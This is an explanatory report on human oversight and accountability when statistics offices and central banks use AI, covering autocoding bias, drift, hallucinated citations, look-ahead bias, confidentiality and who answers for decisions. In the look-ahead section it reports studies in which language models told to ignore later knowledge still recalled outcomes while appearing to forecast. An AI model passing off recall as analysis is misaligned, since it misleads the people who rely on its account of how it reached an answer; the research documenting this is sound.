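# Human Oversight and Accountability for AI-Assisted Analysis in Official Statistics and Central Banking

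## What statistics offices and central banks do, and where AI enters

Official statistics are figures that a public body produces under legal and professional rules on method, impartiality and confidentiality. National statistics offices compile most of them, including population counts, consumer prices and employment. Central banks compile others, mainly on money, credit and financial markets, and also set interest rates to keep inflation low and steady. Governments use the published figures to raise pensions in line with inflation and to divide funding by population. A surprising jobs figure or rate decision immediately moves currencies and bond prices.

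Many staff at statistics offices and central banks now use artificial intelligence (AI) to sort survey answers, write programs, summarise documents and forecast inflation. Who checks that work, and who is accountable when it is wrong, depends a good deal on where in the process they use AI.

### The kinds of AI in use

Machine learning is a family of methods in which a program derives its rules from past examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote, as older software does. During training, the program adjusts its internal settings until its outputs fit known outcomes, and its makers judge it by how well it predicts new cases. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), a bank and research body owned by central banks, writes in *The use of artificial intelligence for policy purposes* (2025) that machine learning puts less emphasis on how a prediction comes about. That is a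 drawback for an institution that has to explain its figures.

A large language model is an AI model that is trained on large amounts of text and produces text or program code in response to instructions. It uses the text so far to estimate how probable each possible next word is. It processes each word in the context of the words around it, so "bank" is treated differently beside "river" than beside "loan". The same model can summarise, translate, classify and program, often with few or no examples of the task, but a fluent answer may still be false. Language models are a type of generative AI, which also includes systems that produce images, sound and video.

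An AI agent is software, usually built around a language model, that carries out a task in several steps using databases and other programs. *Generative artificial intelligence in central banking*, a March 2026 overview by Araujo, Bruno and colleagues, describes how agents might divide statistical work, with one flagging values that look wrong, another estimating missing values, and a third checking those estimates to support the staff who validate them. The European Central Bank (ECB) and the Bank of Thailand have built chains of agents for the simpler task of answering requests for data. If a user asks for last year's inflation in two countries, for example, the agents split the question, query the databases and write a reply.

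### From a survey answer to the unemployment rate

The UK's Office for National Statistics (ONS) publishes an unemployment rate every month. It first asks people in a sample of households about their work in a particular week. Under the international definition, people count as unemployed if they have no job, have looked for one in the past four weeks and could start within two weeks.

Most of the questions have fixed answers, but people describe their jobs in their own words. Someone who writes "engineer" may repair boilers or design bridges. Staff or software then code each description, which means assigning it to a category in a standard classification of occupations or industries. Coding does not affect the headline unemployment rate, because the fixed-answer questions determine who is unemployed, but a systematic coding error would distort the breakdowns by showing jobs growing in the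 wrong industry.

Coding is also the task in which AI has worked most directly with the data. An autocoder is software that codes answers automatically, using fixed rules, machine learning or a language model, and the US Census Bureau already uses one. *Generative AI and official statistics* (Choi, Kipkeeva and colleagues, 2024) describes ClassifAI, an experimental ONS program that assigns free-text answers from labour market surveys to industries. The ONS has since drawn on ClassifAI for Survey Assist, which helps code survey responses. The Australian Bureau of Statistics used language models to help revise the occupation classification itself. Experts reviewed the drafts, and the bureau disclosed its use of AI when it released the new version for comment. Choi and colleagues report a potential saving of more than 1,600 working hours and no stakeholder objections to the use of AI.

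Staff then edit the data, looking for answers that cannot be right, such as a working week of 400 hours, and correcting or removing them. Central banks do the same with their financial data, and some use the isolation forest, a machine-learning method that picks out records that are easy to separate from the rest. The BIS describes a two-step routine in which the model flags suspicious records and experts review them, since an unusual record may be correct. The experts' verdicts are then used to improve the model.

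Imputation fills in missing answers with estimates, for instance by carrying forward what a person said at the previous interview. Choi and colleagues report that some statistics offices use or are exploring generative AI for this. Imputation deserves more attention than it usually gets, because an imputed value in the file looks like any other unless somebody has marked it.

Estimation turns the sample into a figure for the country. Each respondent receives a weight, roughly the number of people in the population for whom that respondent stands, and statisticians adjust the weights so that the sample matches known totals by age, sex and region. The rate is then

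unemployment rate = 100 × U / (U + E),

where U is the sum of the weights of unemployed respondents and E the sum of the weights of those in work. If U comes to 1.8 million and E to 34.2 million, the rate is 5%. Statisticians also remove the regular seasonal pattern, so that school-leavers looking for work in summer do not pass for a downturn.

At this stage, a language model may well have written the program that processes the numbers, even if no model processes them directly. Many offices are moving old programs from commercial packages such as SAS to the free language R, and Ireland's Central Statistics Office built a translator for this using GPT-4, OpenAI's language model. The office put it into production with a filter that detects and blocks sensitive information in the code. Choi and colleagues report that the translator's output needed little manual correction. Still, a mistranslated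 line could change every figure the program computes, a much larger effect than miscoding one job title.

Before release, analysts compare the result with earlier months and other sources, write the commentary, and submit the result and commentary to a senior statistician for sign-off. Statistics Canada has experimented with using language models for commentary. The models draft reports from census data, and staff review the drafts for accuracy. After release, language models also help the public find figures, as in StatsChat, a search tool that the ONS developed for its website. The uses that Choi and colleagues collected do not include sign-off.

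### From data to an interest rate

The Bank of England's Monetary Policy Committee, which sets the UK's main interest rate at eight scheduled meetings a year, watches the unemployment rate closely because a tight labour market tends to push up wages and, in time, prices. When the ONS suspended its unemployment estimates in October 2023 because too few households were answering the survey, the committee had to judge the labour market from weaker evidence.

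Official figures come out weeks or months after the period they cover, so central bank economists estimate the current state of the economy from data already available, such as card spending, business surveys and online prices. They call this nowcasting, and machine learning has widened the range of data they can use. One team used a random forest, a method that combines the results of many decision trees, to filter social media messages about prices and sort them by whether they point to higher inflation, lower inflation or neither. The daily balance between the first two groups gauges inflation expectations. Others turn newspaper articles into an index of economic mood and use it as an input when estimating national output.

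Starting from the nowcast, staff forecast inflation, output and unemployment over the next few years. They combine economic models with judgement and test how the forecast would change if, say, energy prices rose. BIS researchers have adapted the transformer, the AI network design behind language models, to forecast economic series. A machine-learning inflation model has helped ECB staff prepare rate decisions since late 2022, according to Investor.bg's *AI принуждава централните банки да преосмислят инфлацията и лихвените проценти*, a Bulgarian article that relays a Euronews report.

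Staff select and condense this material into briefings for the committee, and a language model can do some of the condensing. Germany's Bundesbank has built a tool that helps staff categorise documents, and the Bank of Italy has compared AI-written summaries of its *Economic Bulletin* with human ones. Araujo, Bruno and colleagues note that better-educated readers who knew the *Bulletin* tended to prefer the human versions. Briefings serve readers with that kind of background, so a model that pleases the general public may not suit a rate-setting committee. Selection matters more than style, because a committee cannot weigh a risk that a summary has left out.

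The nine members then discuss the briefing, whatever software was used to prepare it, and decide by majority vote. The Governor has a casting vote if there is a tie. The Bank publishes the decision with minutes recording how each member voted and why. Central bank economists have also trained language models to interpret such texts. BIS researchers further trained open models on thousands of central bank speeches and papers, which raised the models' accuracy in parsing monetary terms from between 50 and 60% to about 90%. The researchers used the models to classify policy stances and forecast market reactions.

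### Who answers, and to whom

In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), the political scientist Mark Bovens defined accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, in which the actor has a duty to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. All these parts are necessary. An office that publishes a thorough methods paper has been transparent, but it has not been held to account if nobody can question it and no judgement has any effect.

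Human oversight means the arrangements by which people can understand, check, correct or stop an AI system's work. It takes place mostly before or while the system is in use, whereas accountability is a relationship between people and often begins after something has gone wrong. A person can have one responsibility without the other. For example, a clerk who checks machine-coded job titles exercises oversight but does not answer to Parliament for the unemployment rate, while the head of the office does answer for it but may never have seen any of the records.

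The National Statistician, the UK's chief statistician, is formally accountable for UK statistics and has the final say over the methods and release of ONS figures. The UK Statistics Authority, which oversees the ONS, reports to Parliament, whose committees can call its leaders to give evidence. A separate arm of the authority, the Office for Statistics Regulation, judges whether producers have followed the UK Code of Practice and can withdraw a statistic's accreditation. Members of the Bank of England's Monetary Policy Committee answer individually for their votes on interest rates, and a House of Commons committee questions them in public. If inflation moves more than one percentage point from the 2% target, the Governor must also write an open letter to the Chancellor, the UK's finance minister, explaining why and what the Bank will do. The ECB, by contrast, publishes an account of its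 council's discussion but does not disclose how each member voted.

Both chains exclude ministers by design. Voters judge governments by unemployment and inflation, which gives ministers a motive to delay a bad figure or choose a flattering method. Even a true figure is of little use if people believe a minister arranged it. In August 2025 US President Donald Trump dismissed Erika McEntarfer, the commissioner of the Bureau of Labor Statistics, hours after the bureau published weak jobs data. The standard argument for keeping ministers away from interest rates is that a cut raises employment before it raises prices, so a government facing an election is tempted to cut too far. Firms and workers who expect this raise prices and wages in advance, and the country ends up with more inflation and no lasting gain in jobs. Parliament therefore gives the decision to officials with a fixed goal. Voters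 cannot remove those officials, so much of their accountability has to come from the duty to give reasons rather than from elections.

Statistics offices share a set of international principles. European statisticians drafted the Fundamental Principles of Official Statistics in 1991, the UN Statistical Commission adopted them in 1994, and the General Assembly endorsed them in 2014. The UN Statistics Division's *The Fundamental Principles of Official Statistics* lists ten principles, three of which bear most directly on AI.

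Principle 2 requires agencies to choose their methods on strictly professional grounds, including scientific principles and professional ethics. Choosing an autocoder is a choice of method, so statisticians should make it, not a minister or a software vendor. Principle 3 requires agencies to present information on the sources, methods and procedures of their statistics according to scientific standards. Language models make this harder because, as Choi and colleagues point out, users struggle to trace an output back to its inputs. Principle 6 requires agencies to keep data on individual people and firms strictly confidential and use them only for statistical purposes. An employee who pastes survey answers into a public chatbot risks breaching that confidentiality. The principles also bind central banks when they compile official statistics, but there is no equivalent set of principles for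 interest-rate decisions, which each bank's own law governs.

### How far adoption has gone

Almost every institution reports some use of AI, but far fewer depend on it. The Irving Fisher Committee, a forum for central bank statistics hosted by the BIS, surveyed its members between September and November 2024 and received responses from 60 jurisdictions, nearly half of them in Europe. *Governance and implementation of artificial intelligence in central banks* (Araujo, Schmidt and colleagues, 2025) reports that 88% of respondents used generative AI, mainly to produce text and code. Only about a quarter had several AI applications in full production. About a third had a policy on the use of AI, and three quarters restricted the tools that staff could use. Respondents expected the largest effects in cyber security, research and statistics, and smaller ones in monetary policy.

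Statistics offices reported similar use that year. The UN Economic Commission for Europe surveyed 37 national and four international organisations, and Choi and colleagues report that only 5% made no use of generative AI. The survey found 71% using or testing it for programming, 46% for data processing and 39% for analysis. Most had no policy in place. These shares include pilots and trials, so they measure interest at least as much as reliance.

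Later surveys suggest that AI's role in central banks is growing, though their results differ widely, largely because of their wording. *Artificial Intelligence in Central Banking* (2026), a survey by the SEACEN Centre, a training and research body for Asian central banks, found that 17 of 19 institutions actively used AI and nine used it in their monetary policy departments. It also reports that 95% applied AI to economic analysis and forecasting. This exceeds the share actively using AI at all, so it must include plans or trials. The centre approached 33 institutions, and those with something to report may have been more likely to reply. Among 44 central banks in Central Banking's *AI surges as focus for strategic planning* (2026), half called AI a key strategic goal, up from 30.8% a year earlier. In Central Banking's *Economics Benchmarks 2026 report* (2026), central bank economists rated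 AI's effect on their work at three out of five, nearly 50% above the scores for 2023 and 2024.

Surveys that ask stricter questions find lower AI adoption. A Cambridge University survey that included 130 central banks and financial authorities found "advanced" adoption at two in ten regulators, according to Global News' *Regulators lag banks in AI as Anthropic's Mythos raises oversight concerns* (2026). In a 2025 survey on foreign reserve management by OMFIF, a think tank for central banks and public investors, 61% of central banks said that AI was not yet supporting their operations in any meaningful way. According to OMFIF's *Central banks are confronting the AI dilemma* (2025), institutions managing reserves kept AI away from decisions with financial, reputational or political consequences.

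The UK's Office for Statistics Regulation concludes in *State of the Statistical System 2026* (2026) that AI in official statistics is still used mainly for research and development, testing and administrative support, with little use in routine production. It bases this on its regulatory work, not a full count. The regulator found that the UK has no single overall view of how much statistics producers use AI. It asked the National Statistician's Office to set out how existing standards apply, so that producers can explain which tools they rely on.

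## How automated analysis goes wrong

An autocoder can put almost every record in the right category and still produce a wrong total, because its mistakes may not cancel out. As in many failures of automated analysis, the published figure looks normal, and people discover the error only when they compare the figure with other evidence.

### Systematic coding error

Suppose that 10% of workers belong to some occupation, and that the autocoder finds 90% of them but wrongly adds 2% of everyone else. The measured share is then

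0.90 × 10% + 0.02 × 90% = 9% + 1.8% = 10.8%.

The autocoder codes 97.2% of records correctly, but it overstates the occupation's share of workers by 0.8 percentage points. It wrongly adds more people than it misses because far more workers are outside the occupation than in it. One in six people in the category does not belong there, so the occupation's average pay will also be wrong.

Developers usually judge a classifier by its accuracy on individual records, but users of a statistic need an accurate total. A classifier that labels most records correctly can still produce a biased total if its errors don't cancel out. *Improving the output quality of official statistics based on machine learning algorithms* (Meertens, Diks and colleagues, 2021) calls this misclassification bias.

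With 50,000 records, the sampling error (the typical gap that chance creates between a sample and the population) is about 0.14 points. A reader would see 10.8% with a 95% margin of about 0.3 points either side, a range that excludes the true value. Quadrupling the sample would halve the sampling error but leave the 0.8-point bias unchanged.

The errors also shrink measured changes over time. If the true share rises from 10% to 12%, the measured share rises from 10.8% to 12.56%, an increase of 1.76 points instead of 2. The same error rates would turn a true share of 1% into 2.9% and one of 30% into 28.4%, making small occupations look too large and large ones too small.

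Statisticians can undo the bias if they know the error rates:

true share = (measured share − false-positive rate) / (detection rate − false-positive rate).

Here the autocoder finds 90% of members (the detection rate) and wrongly adds 2% of everyone else (the false-positive rate), so the result is (10.8 − 2) / (90 − 2) = 10%. With many occupations, the same calculation uses a confusion matrix, a table of how often records from each true category are assigned to each category.

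Staff estimate the error rates by coding a random test sample by hand, which adds its own uncertainty. Under the variance formula from Meertens and colleagues, a test sample of 1,000 records would leave the corrected share in this example with a typical error of about 0.6 percentage points, nearly as large as the bias that the correction removes.

The formula also assumes that the error rates stay the same. If a new job title spreads through the occupation and the detection rate falls to 80%, the measured share drops to 9.8%, which the formula, still using the old rates, adjusts to 8.9%. Readers would see the occupation lose more than a tenth of its workers even though employment had not changed. A fall in detection and a fall in employment both lower the measured share, and staff need a fresh hand-coded sample to tell them apart because the formula cannot.

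Meertens and colleagues compare this method with the calibration estimator, which uses the test sample to estimate what fraction of the records in each assigned category truly belong to the occupation. The calibration estimator is more accurate when the test sample comes from the same period as the data. Once the true share changes, however, it gives wrong estimates even if the error rates stay the same, because those fractions depend on the old share. In the example, it would show the rise from 10% to 12% as a rise to about 11.4%. The uncorrected series would show the change more accurately, so an office that used the calibration estimator could improve its estimate of the level but make its estimate of the trend worse.

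Language models also sometimes decline to classify a record. *Who Gets Counted?* (2026), a study of software that infers race and gender from names, finds that a correction using a single confusion matrix cannot remove the bias that arises when refusals are more common in some groups. Suppose an autocoder declined to code 20% of the occupation's members and 5% of everyone else, and coded the rest perfectly. Dropping the refused records would put the occupation's share at 8.6% instead of the true 10%. Clerical review of those records would close the gap.

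Rare occupations are at particular risk of being miscoded. An autocoder optimized for overall accuracy loses little accuracy if it never assigns a category that has few training examples. Dumpert (2025) warns in *On the Interplay of Legal Requirements, Quality Aspects and Ethical Risks* that such a category may drop out of the coding altogether. The damage would be worst in detailed tables, such as occupation by sex and region, where the count for a rare occupation would be implausibly small or missing.

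### Drift as language changes

Drift is a change over time in the data, or in the link between the data and the right answer, that makes a model less accurate. In coding, it often comes from changes in language. An autocoder trained before "data scientist" became a common job title has no examples of it, and the work that an older title describes can also change.

Lynda Laughlin, who heads the US Census Bureau's industry and occupation statistics branch, said that the bureau's older autocoder depended heavily on maintenance and did less well as language evolved and the quality of answers fell (quoted in Gerard, 2026, *Federal Statistics Enters the Age of AI — Carefully*). Meertens and colleagues note that offices often estimate a model once and then run it for a long time, because hand-coding a new test sample every month or quarter is expensive.

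Slow drift is hard to spot in published figures. If the detection rate fell by one point a year, the share of the occupation in the example would appear to fall by 0.1 points each year. Analysts could easily mistake this for an ordinary decline, but they are more likely to question a sudden jump.

Language models are trained on a much wider range of wording than older autocoders, which should help with unusual answers, but their training does not cover job titles that spread after it ended. An overall accuracy score cannot show where a model's errors concentrate or how they affect published statistics, and Laughlin said that agencies need to know both.

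### Different answers on different runs

A conventional program gives the same output for the same input. A language model usually picks each next word partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At a temperature of zero, the model should always pick the most probable word, so the same input should always produce the same answer.

A language model can give different answers to the same question even at zero temperature, the setting that minimizes randomness. In *Total Recall?*, a Federal Reserve working paper, Crane, Karra and Soto (2025) repeatedly asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model from the AI company Anthropic, for past US economic figures. At zero temperature, the first 50 characters matched in only 42% of pairs of answers to the same question. Estimates of GDP growth for a given quarter had a standard deviation of 0.76 percentage points, barely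 less than the 0.79 at the normal setting. Crane and colleagues therefore ran each question several times and averaged the results.

How much this matters depends on the task. Random differences in individual codes mostly cancel out across thousands of records, although the office may be unable to reproduce, and therefore explain, the code it gave to a particular answer. A forecast or summary is a single output, so staff will not know whether another attempt would have given a different message unless they run it repeatedly.

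A new model version is a bigger threat to a published series, because it can shift many records in the same direction. Suppose the office in the example adopts a better model, which finds 92% of the occupation's members and wrongly adds only 1.5% of everyone else. The measured share falls from 10.8% to 10.55%. The new figure is closer to the true share, but the published series shows a decline of 0.25 percentage points that did not happen.

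An office can measure such a break by running both versions on the same month's data, if it knows about the change and can still use the old version. *ChatMacro* (Alam, Boyle and colleagues, 2026) notes that vendors may roll out updates automatically and in stages. Some vendors offer dated versions that do not change, which helps while they remain available.

### Invented facts and references

A language model generates text by predicting likely next words, and references follow a predictable format of surnames, year, title and journal. The model can therefore produce a convincing citation to a publication that does not exist, an error known as a hallucination.

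Australia's employment department paid the consultancy Deloitte about A$440,000 to review the system that applies penalties to jobseekers on benefits. Soon after the department published the report in 2025, Christopher Rudge, a University of Sydney academic, noticed that it cited academic works that did not exist. Neither Deloitte nor the department had caught these false references before publication. The report also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment. Deloitte issued a corrected version, which disclosed the use of an OpenAI language model, and agreed to repay part of the fee.

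That report came from a consultancy, not from a statistics office or central bank. The BIS's *Governance of AI adoption in central banks* (2025), written by a group of central banks from the Americas, includes hallucinations in its table of risks, but the table gives no central bank example. The group also warns that people can put less effort into checking output when it sounds authoritative. This danger is close to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion when other evidence shows that it is wrong.

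Some errors are harder to notice than a made-up source. Statistics offices revise GDP several times after first publishing it. When Crane and colleagues asked a language model for the fully revised growth rate, its answers resembled a blend of about 40% first estimate and 60% revised figure. An economist who copied such an answer into a briefing could quote a growth rate that no statistics office had published.

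Fabricated claims in a statistical release are most likely to appear in the commentary. The employment figure might be correct while the accompanying text attributes it to a strike that never happened. Most readers cannot check such an explanation, and newspapers may well repeat it.

### Look-ahead bias in forecasts

Central banks usually judge a forecasting method by backtesting it. They supply the data that were available on some past date and compare the resulting forecast with what happened. Economists can re-estimate an ordinary statistical model using only data up to that date, but they cannot do this with a commercial language model, whose training data include the years that followed. The model may reproduce an outcome from its training data when it appears to predict it, a problem called look-ahead bias.

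*The Memorization Problem* (Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu, 2025) tested how much economic data OpenAI's GPT-4o could reproduce from only the name of a series and a date. For months before the model's training data ended in October 2023, the unemployment rates it gave were off by an average of 0.03 percentage points. For later months, the average error was 0.26 percentage points.

They then told the model to ignore everything after 2010 and forecast whether quarterly GDP growth would exceed 2.5%. It was right for 97.6% of quarters before the cutoff and 98.0% of quarters after it, so the instruction made no visible difference. For quarters after its training data ended, it was right only 40% of the time. There were only about six such quarters, too few to be strong evidence on their own, but the near-perfect accuracy after 2010 is hard to explain unless the model was recalling outcomes from its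 training data.

Lopez-Lira and colleagues go further and argue that a backtest cannot measure forecasting skill at all once the outcome is in the model's training data. A good forecast could come from analysis or from recall. A poor forecast is no more informative, since the model may only be following the prompt's instruction to respond as if the outcome were unknown.

The same problem arises when models analyze old texts. Suppose a central bank uses a language model to score the mood of a 2007 article about housing. The model's training data cover the 2008 crash, so it may label the article negative when an analyst in 2007 would have called it optimistic. An index of economic mood built from such scores would seem to give early warning of a crisis.

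For every day in a 60-week period starting in January 2014, Crane and colleagues asked the model which month's data were the latest available for each of 13 US indicators. On 20.2% of days, most answers for at least one indicator cited data that the agency had not yet released. Errors were fairly rare for any single indicator, but the share of days affected was higher because errors for different indicators fell on different days. A prompt that told the model to be less cautious improved its accuracy for construction spending and worsened it for consumer prices.

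Backtests can lead policymakers to expect more accuracy than a model achieves in live use. Every hour from May 2024 to June 2025, Alam and colleagues asked GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model without internet access, to estimate current US inflation. They also ran backtests for earlier dates and compared the model's accuracy with that of the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland's inflation nowcast. The model's mean squared error was 2.2 times the Cleveland Fed's in backtests up to April 2023, and 7.3 times in live use.

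One of those backtests shows the leak directly. Alam and colleagues asked the model to forecast inflation a year ahead as if it were May 2021. It forecast 8.6% in 17.5% of its answers, close to the actual rate of 8.53%, although US inflation had not exceeded 5% in the previous ten years.

Eliseev and Seleznev (2026), in *Fake Date Tests*, offer a check for look-ahead bias that needs no new data. The two Bank of Russia economists gave three language models the same economic figures twice, once with the real date and once with a date in 2030, and both times told them to use no outside knowledge from after a cutoff date. If the models had complied, the two sets of forecasts should have matched. All three models failed the test, with especially large gaps around the 2007–2009 financial crisis and the 2020 pandemic. Because a model might also react to a date for some other reason, Eliseev and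 Seleznev treat a failure as grounds to distrust the backtest, not as proof of look-ahead bias.

*Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) describes another check, a regression that tests whether the link between a model's forecasts and the outcomes depends on how well the model recalls those outcomes. If it does, recall is probably contributing to the model's apparent forecasting skill.

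All this is stronger evidence against backtests than against the forecasts themselves. In *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran four language models with web search for six months. They collected the models' estimates of 16 US indicators before each official release, so the outcomes could not have been in the training data. GPT-5, a newer OpenAI model, tied with the consensus of professional economists on the study's overall score.

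Web search may explain part of the contrast with GPT-4 Turbo, but perhaps not all of it, since adding search results to GPT-4 Turbo's prompts did not reliably improve its accuracy. Live tests are also slow, because an office may wait months for enough outcomes, and by then the vendor may have replaced the model. Testing on dates after the model's training data ends would be quicker, but the cutoff can be uncertain. Alam and colleagues found that OpenAI gave both April and December 2023 as the cutoff for GPT-4 Turbo.

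### Confidential records and outside vendors

Staff who use a commercial language model often send their text to the vendor's computers. The BIS group warns that an AI tool may store what users type, train on it and inadvertently reveal it to other users. Cordell Golden, a data scientist at the US National Center for Health Statistics, also said at the event Gerard describes that models can retain the information they receive.

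Removing names gives limited protection. Dumpert notes that a few data points can be enough to identify a person, and companies may be even easier to identify. Lopez-Lira and colleagues masked the names, numbers, places and dates in a statement from a company's call with investors, but GPT-4o still identified the furniture maker Ethan Allen and the correct quarter and year. Calls with investors are public, so the model's training data probably included related text, which would not be the case for a confidential survey answer. However, a large firm's answers could still contain enough detail for someone in the same industry to recognise the firm.

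A leak does not show in the published figure. It can affect later statistics if people lose trust in the office and stop answering its surveys. The estimates then become noisier, and they may be biased if those who still answer differ from those who do not. At a central bank the harm could be immediate, because anyone who saw a draft forecast or briefing before a rate decision could trade on it.

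Dependence on a vendor can also disrupt an office's work. If the service fails on the day an office processes its survey, the unemployment rate may come out late. If the vendor withdraws a model, the office must switch to another and explain any break in the series. The BIS group adds that central banks cannot adapt an outside product as their needs change, and that having few alternatives weakens their bargaining position.

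Reliance on the same few vendors could also produce correlated error, where a system and its checker make the same mistake and the check therefore misses it. Analysts often compare a figure with those of neighbouring countries to see whether it is plausible. If all the countries' statistical offices code their surveys with the same model, that comparison may miss a mistake they share.

### Two official lists of risks

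The BIS group sorts the risks of AI in central banks into eight types.

| Type of risk | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Strategic | Using AI without a clear plan, in ways that harm the bank's reputation |
| Operational | Legal uncertainty, weak processes, gaps in staff skills, poor control of data |
| Information security, privacy and cyber security | Leaks through prompts, corrupted data, new openings for attackers |
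| Information and communication technology | Software faults, outages, AI systems with more permissions than they need |
| Third party | Reliance on a few vendors, and their handling of sensitive data |
| Model | Imprecise results, hallucinations, inconsistent answers, misplaced confidence, lack of transparency |
| Environmental, ethical and social | Energy use, biased or inappropriate output |
| Reputational | Loss of public trust after any of the other failures |

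The risk types overlap. An unannounced model update, for instance, is a third-party, operational and model risk, so three departments might each assume that another is watching for it. The table omits look-ahead bias, a serious gap for a central bank choosing a forecasting tool.

Dumpert, who works at Germany's Federal Statistical Office, listed six risks of using machine learning in statistical production. They are the opposites of goals that recur in earlier frameworks, such as fairness and transparency. The risks are incorrect statistics, linked records that allow profiling of individuals, the transfer of responsibility to an algorithm, leaks of sensitive data, the amplification of unwanted biases, and environmental harm.

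Dumpert argues that a wrong code for one person is not critical as long as the statistic is accurate enough. That is reasonable for a published total, but an office can rely on this argument only if it measures the error in the total. In the example, the share was wrong despite 97.2% accuracy on individual records.

The transfer of responsibility to algorithms is a problem of accountability more than accuracy. If an algorithm classifies someone's occupation and nobody can trace how, no person answers for the decision and no court can review it. Dumpert writes that under German law the statistical office, not the algorithm, is always the one acting.

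## The case for keeping decisions with named people

Under German law, the statistical office is always the one acting, but somebody inside the office still has to act. Many central bankers hold that people must make every decision for which their institution is accountable, although AI may help them prepare it. Outsiders then know whom to question and, if necessary, whom to remove. How much this requires depends on what counts as a decision, because software that selects the evidence can influence a vote even if only people vote.

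### Where four central bankers draw the line

Michele Bullock, governor of the Reserve Bank of Australia (RBA), said in a September 2025 lecture, *Technology and the Future of Central Banking at the RBA*, that the bank was not using AI "to formulate or set monetary policy or any other policy". Its staff did use AI for research and analysis. One tool answers questions using nearly 20,000 of the bank's documents, and another searches notes from more than 22,000 conversations with businesses. Indicators drawn from those notes improved the bank's forecasts of wage growth. Bullock said that this work feeds into policy decisions, so AI affects what the people who vote on interest rates know about wages.

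James Benford (2025), in *Data governance to set us free*, gave a broader rule for the Bank of England, where he then led the work on data: "We do not use AI to make decisions." The Bank's policy also lists approved tools, prohibits others and keeps AI out of certain activities. The rule covers both interest rates and the supervision of commercial banks. But the Bank was building software for supervision that summarises firms' documents and highlights areas for deeper investigation, and choosing what to investigate is arguably a decision too. Benford said that the Bank was also developing an AI strategy, and acknowledged that agents acting on people's behalf would change "the position of humans in the loop".

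Elvira Nabiullina, governor of the Bank of Russia, drew the line slightly earlier, before the discussion begins. According to TASS's *Bank of Russia uses AI technologies for analysis*, Nabiullina told a press conference in April 2026 that the bank used AI for routine work and the first stage of data analysis, but not when discussing or deciding monetary policy. Nabiullina added that AI could not replace professionals in analysis "so far", which makes the position partly a judgement about current software that could change as software improves.

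In a February speech, *Operationalizing AI at the Federal Reserve*, Federal Reserve governor Christopher Waller (2026) listed "human accountability for decisions" among the safeguards a central bank needs. The speech was mostly about everyday operations. In one example, an employee returned from holiday to a full inbox and had an AI tool summarise and sort it. Waller said that the tool does the first pass and "The human makes the decisions." But the tool's sorting determined what the employee read first, and a message it wrongly ranked as unimportant could have waited for days.

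Later in the speech, Waller said that "AI use is not optional". The regional Reserve Banks are building basic AI skills and use into employees' performance goals, on the principle that "What gets measured gets done." This is compatible with the call for human accountability, since employers have long required staff to use spreadsheets and still held them responsible for the results. But the goals Waller described reward use, and he mentioned no goal for catching AI errors or recognising when a task is better done without AI. An employee could be held responsible for a mistake made with a tool they had little freedom to refuse. In that case, the managers who set the goal should be held responsible too.

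All four speakers leave room for AI in the preparation of decisions, and so does the ECB. Piero Cipollone, a member of its executive board, argued in 2024 that judgement, responsibility and decisions should stay with people (Vanderhulst, *Piero Cipollone believes that AI presents both potential and risks for economy*). *How AI is forcing central banks to rethink inflation and rates* (Euronews, 2026) reports that the ECB was already using a machine-learning inflation model to prepare rate decisions. The model draws on roughly 60 indicators, and staff update it several times a quarter. Mustacchi (2026) argues in *When central banks use AI, who is accountable?* that such use makes the distinction between supporting a decision and making one less reassuring than it sounds, because a system that affects which risks a bank takes seriously also affects the reasoning that follows.

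### Powers that the law gives to particular people

The argument from delegation starts from the fact that legislatures give certain powers, such as setting interest rates, to particular office-holders on the condition that the legislature can question and replace those people. The office-holders therefore may not pass these powers to a substitute that the legislature did not choose and cannot call to account. An AI system would be such a substitute, so the office-holders must decide for themselves.

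*Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) describes how legislators can control central bankers who know more economics than they do. With help from staff economists, legislators can see whether inflation is on target, judge the bankers' testimony and use the appointments process to change the leadership. The paper also cites Paul Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, who holds that delegation to independent agencies is legitimate only with a clear and limited mandate, transparency and explicit limits on its scope.

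European Union law has a parallel to the ban on delegating power. Under the Meroni doctrine, named after a 1958 court judgment, an EU institution may give an agency only "clearly defined executive powers", subject to court review and the institution's supervision (Simoncini, 2025). It may not delegate discretion so wide that using it amounts to making economic policy. The doctrine concerns agencies and does not mention AI, but the distinction applies well to AI too. Assigning job descriptions to a fixed list of occupations is a defined task that staff can supervise, whereas deciding how much unemployment to risk to bring inflation down sooner is a matter of discretion.

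However, a legislature could change the law. Galetta and Hofmann (2023), in *Evolving AI based automation*, argue that public bodies in the EU can lawfully automate decisions if legislation sets out in some detail what the system may do and each decision comes with detailed reasons, especially about the data used. The argument from delegation therefore establishes who would have to authorise an AI rate-setter, but not that authorising one would be a mistake.

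It is also too easy to satisfy on paper, because a committee that always voted for a model's recommendation would keep its legal power without exercising it. English public law generally guards against this by letting a court set aside a decision if the official merely followed a rigid policy or someone else's instructions. But few people would bring such a case over an interest rate, so in practice the safeguard is the questioning committee members face afterwards.

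### Reasons that someone can defend

A public body owes reasons to the people its decisions affect. Those reasons are worth little unless the people or their representatives can question them further and do something about a bad answer. Only a person can face such questioning and its consequences. As Mustacchi puts it, an algorithm cannot defend a decision in public or take responsibility for an error. By this argument, a person must answer for each decision.

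In the UK, this questioning adds to the published explanation by letting a parliamentary committee hear where policymakers disagree about the same economy. The Treasury Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026) records a hearing on 24 February at which MPs asked four members of the Bank of England's Monetary Policy Committee to explain their votes. Alan Taylor, who had repeatedly voted for rate cuts, saw a growing risk that inflation would fall below target. Megan Greene, who had voted to hold rates, worried that wage growth might stop slowing.

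Dame Harriett Baldwin, a member of the Treasury Committee, then asked Huw Pill, the Bank's chief economist, whether the October 2024 Budget had eliminated more or fewer jobs than the 50,000 the official budget forecaster had expected. Pill declined to say. When Baldwin replied that this was Pill's job, Pill answered that the job was to get inflation to 2%, and that it was difficult to separate the Budget's effect on employment from other influences. A listener might find that evasive or candid, but the exchange revealed a gap in the Bank's knowledge and a disagreement about its duties, both of which a prepared statement would probably have left out.

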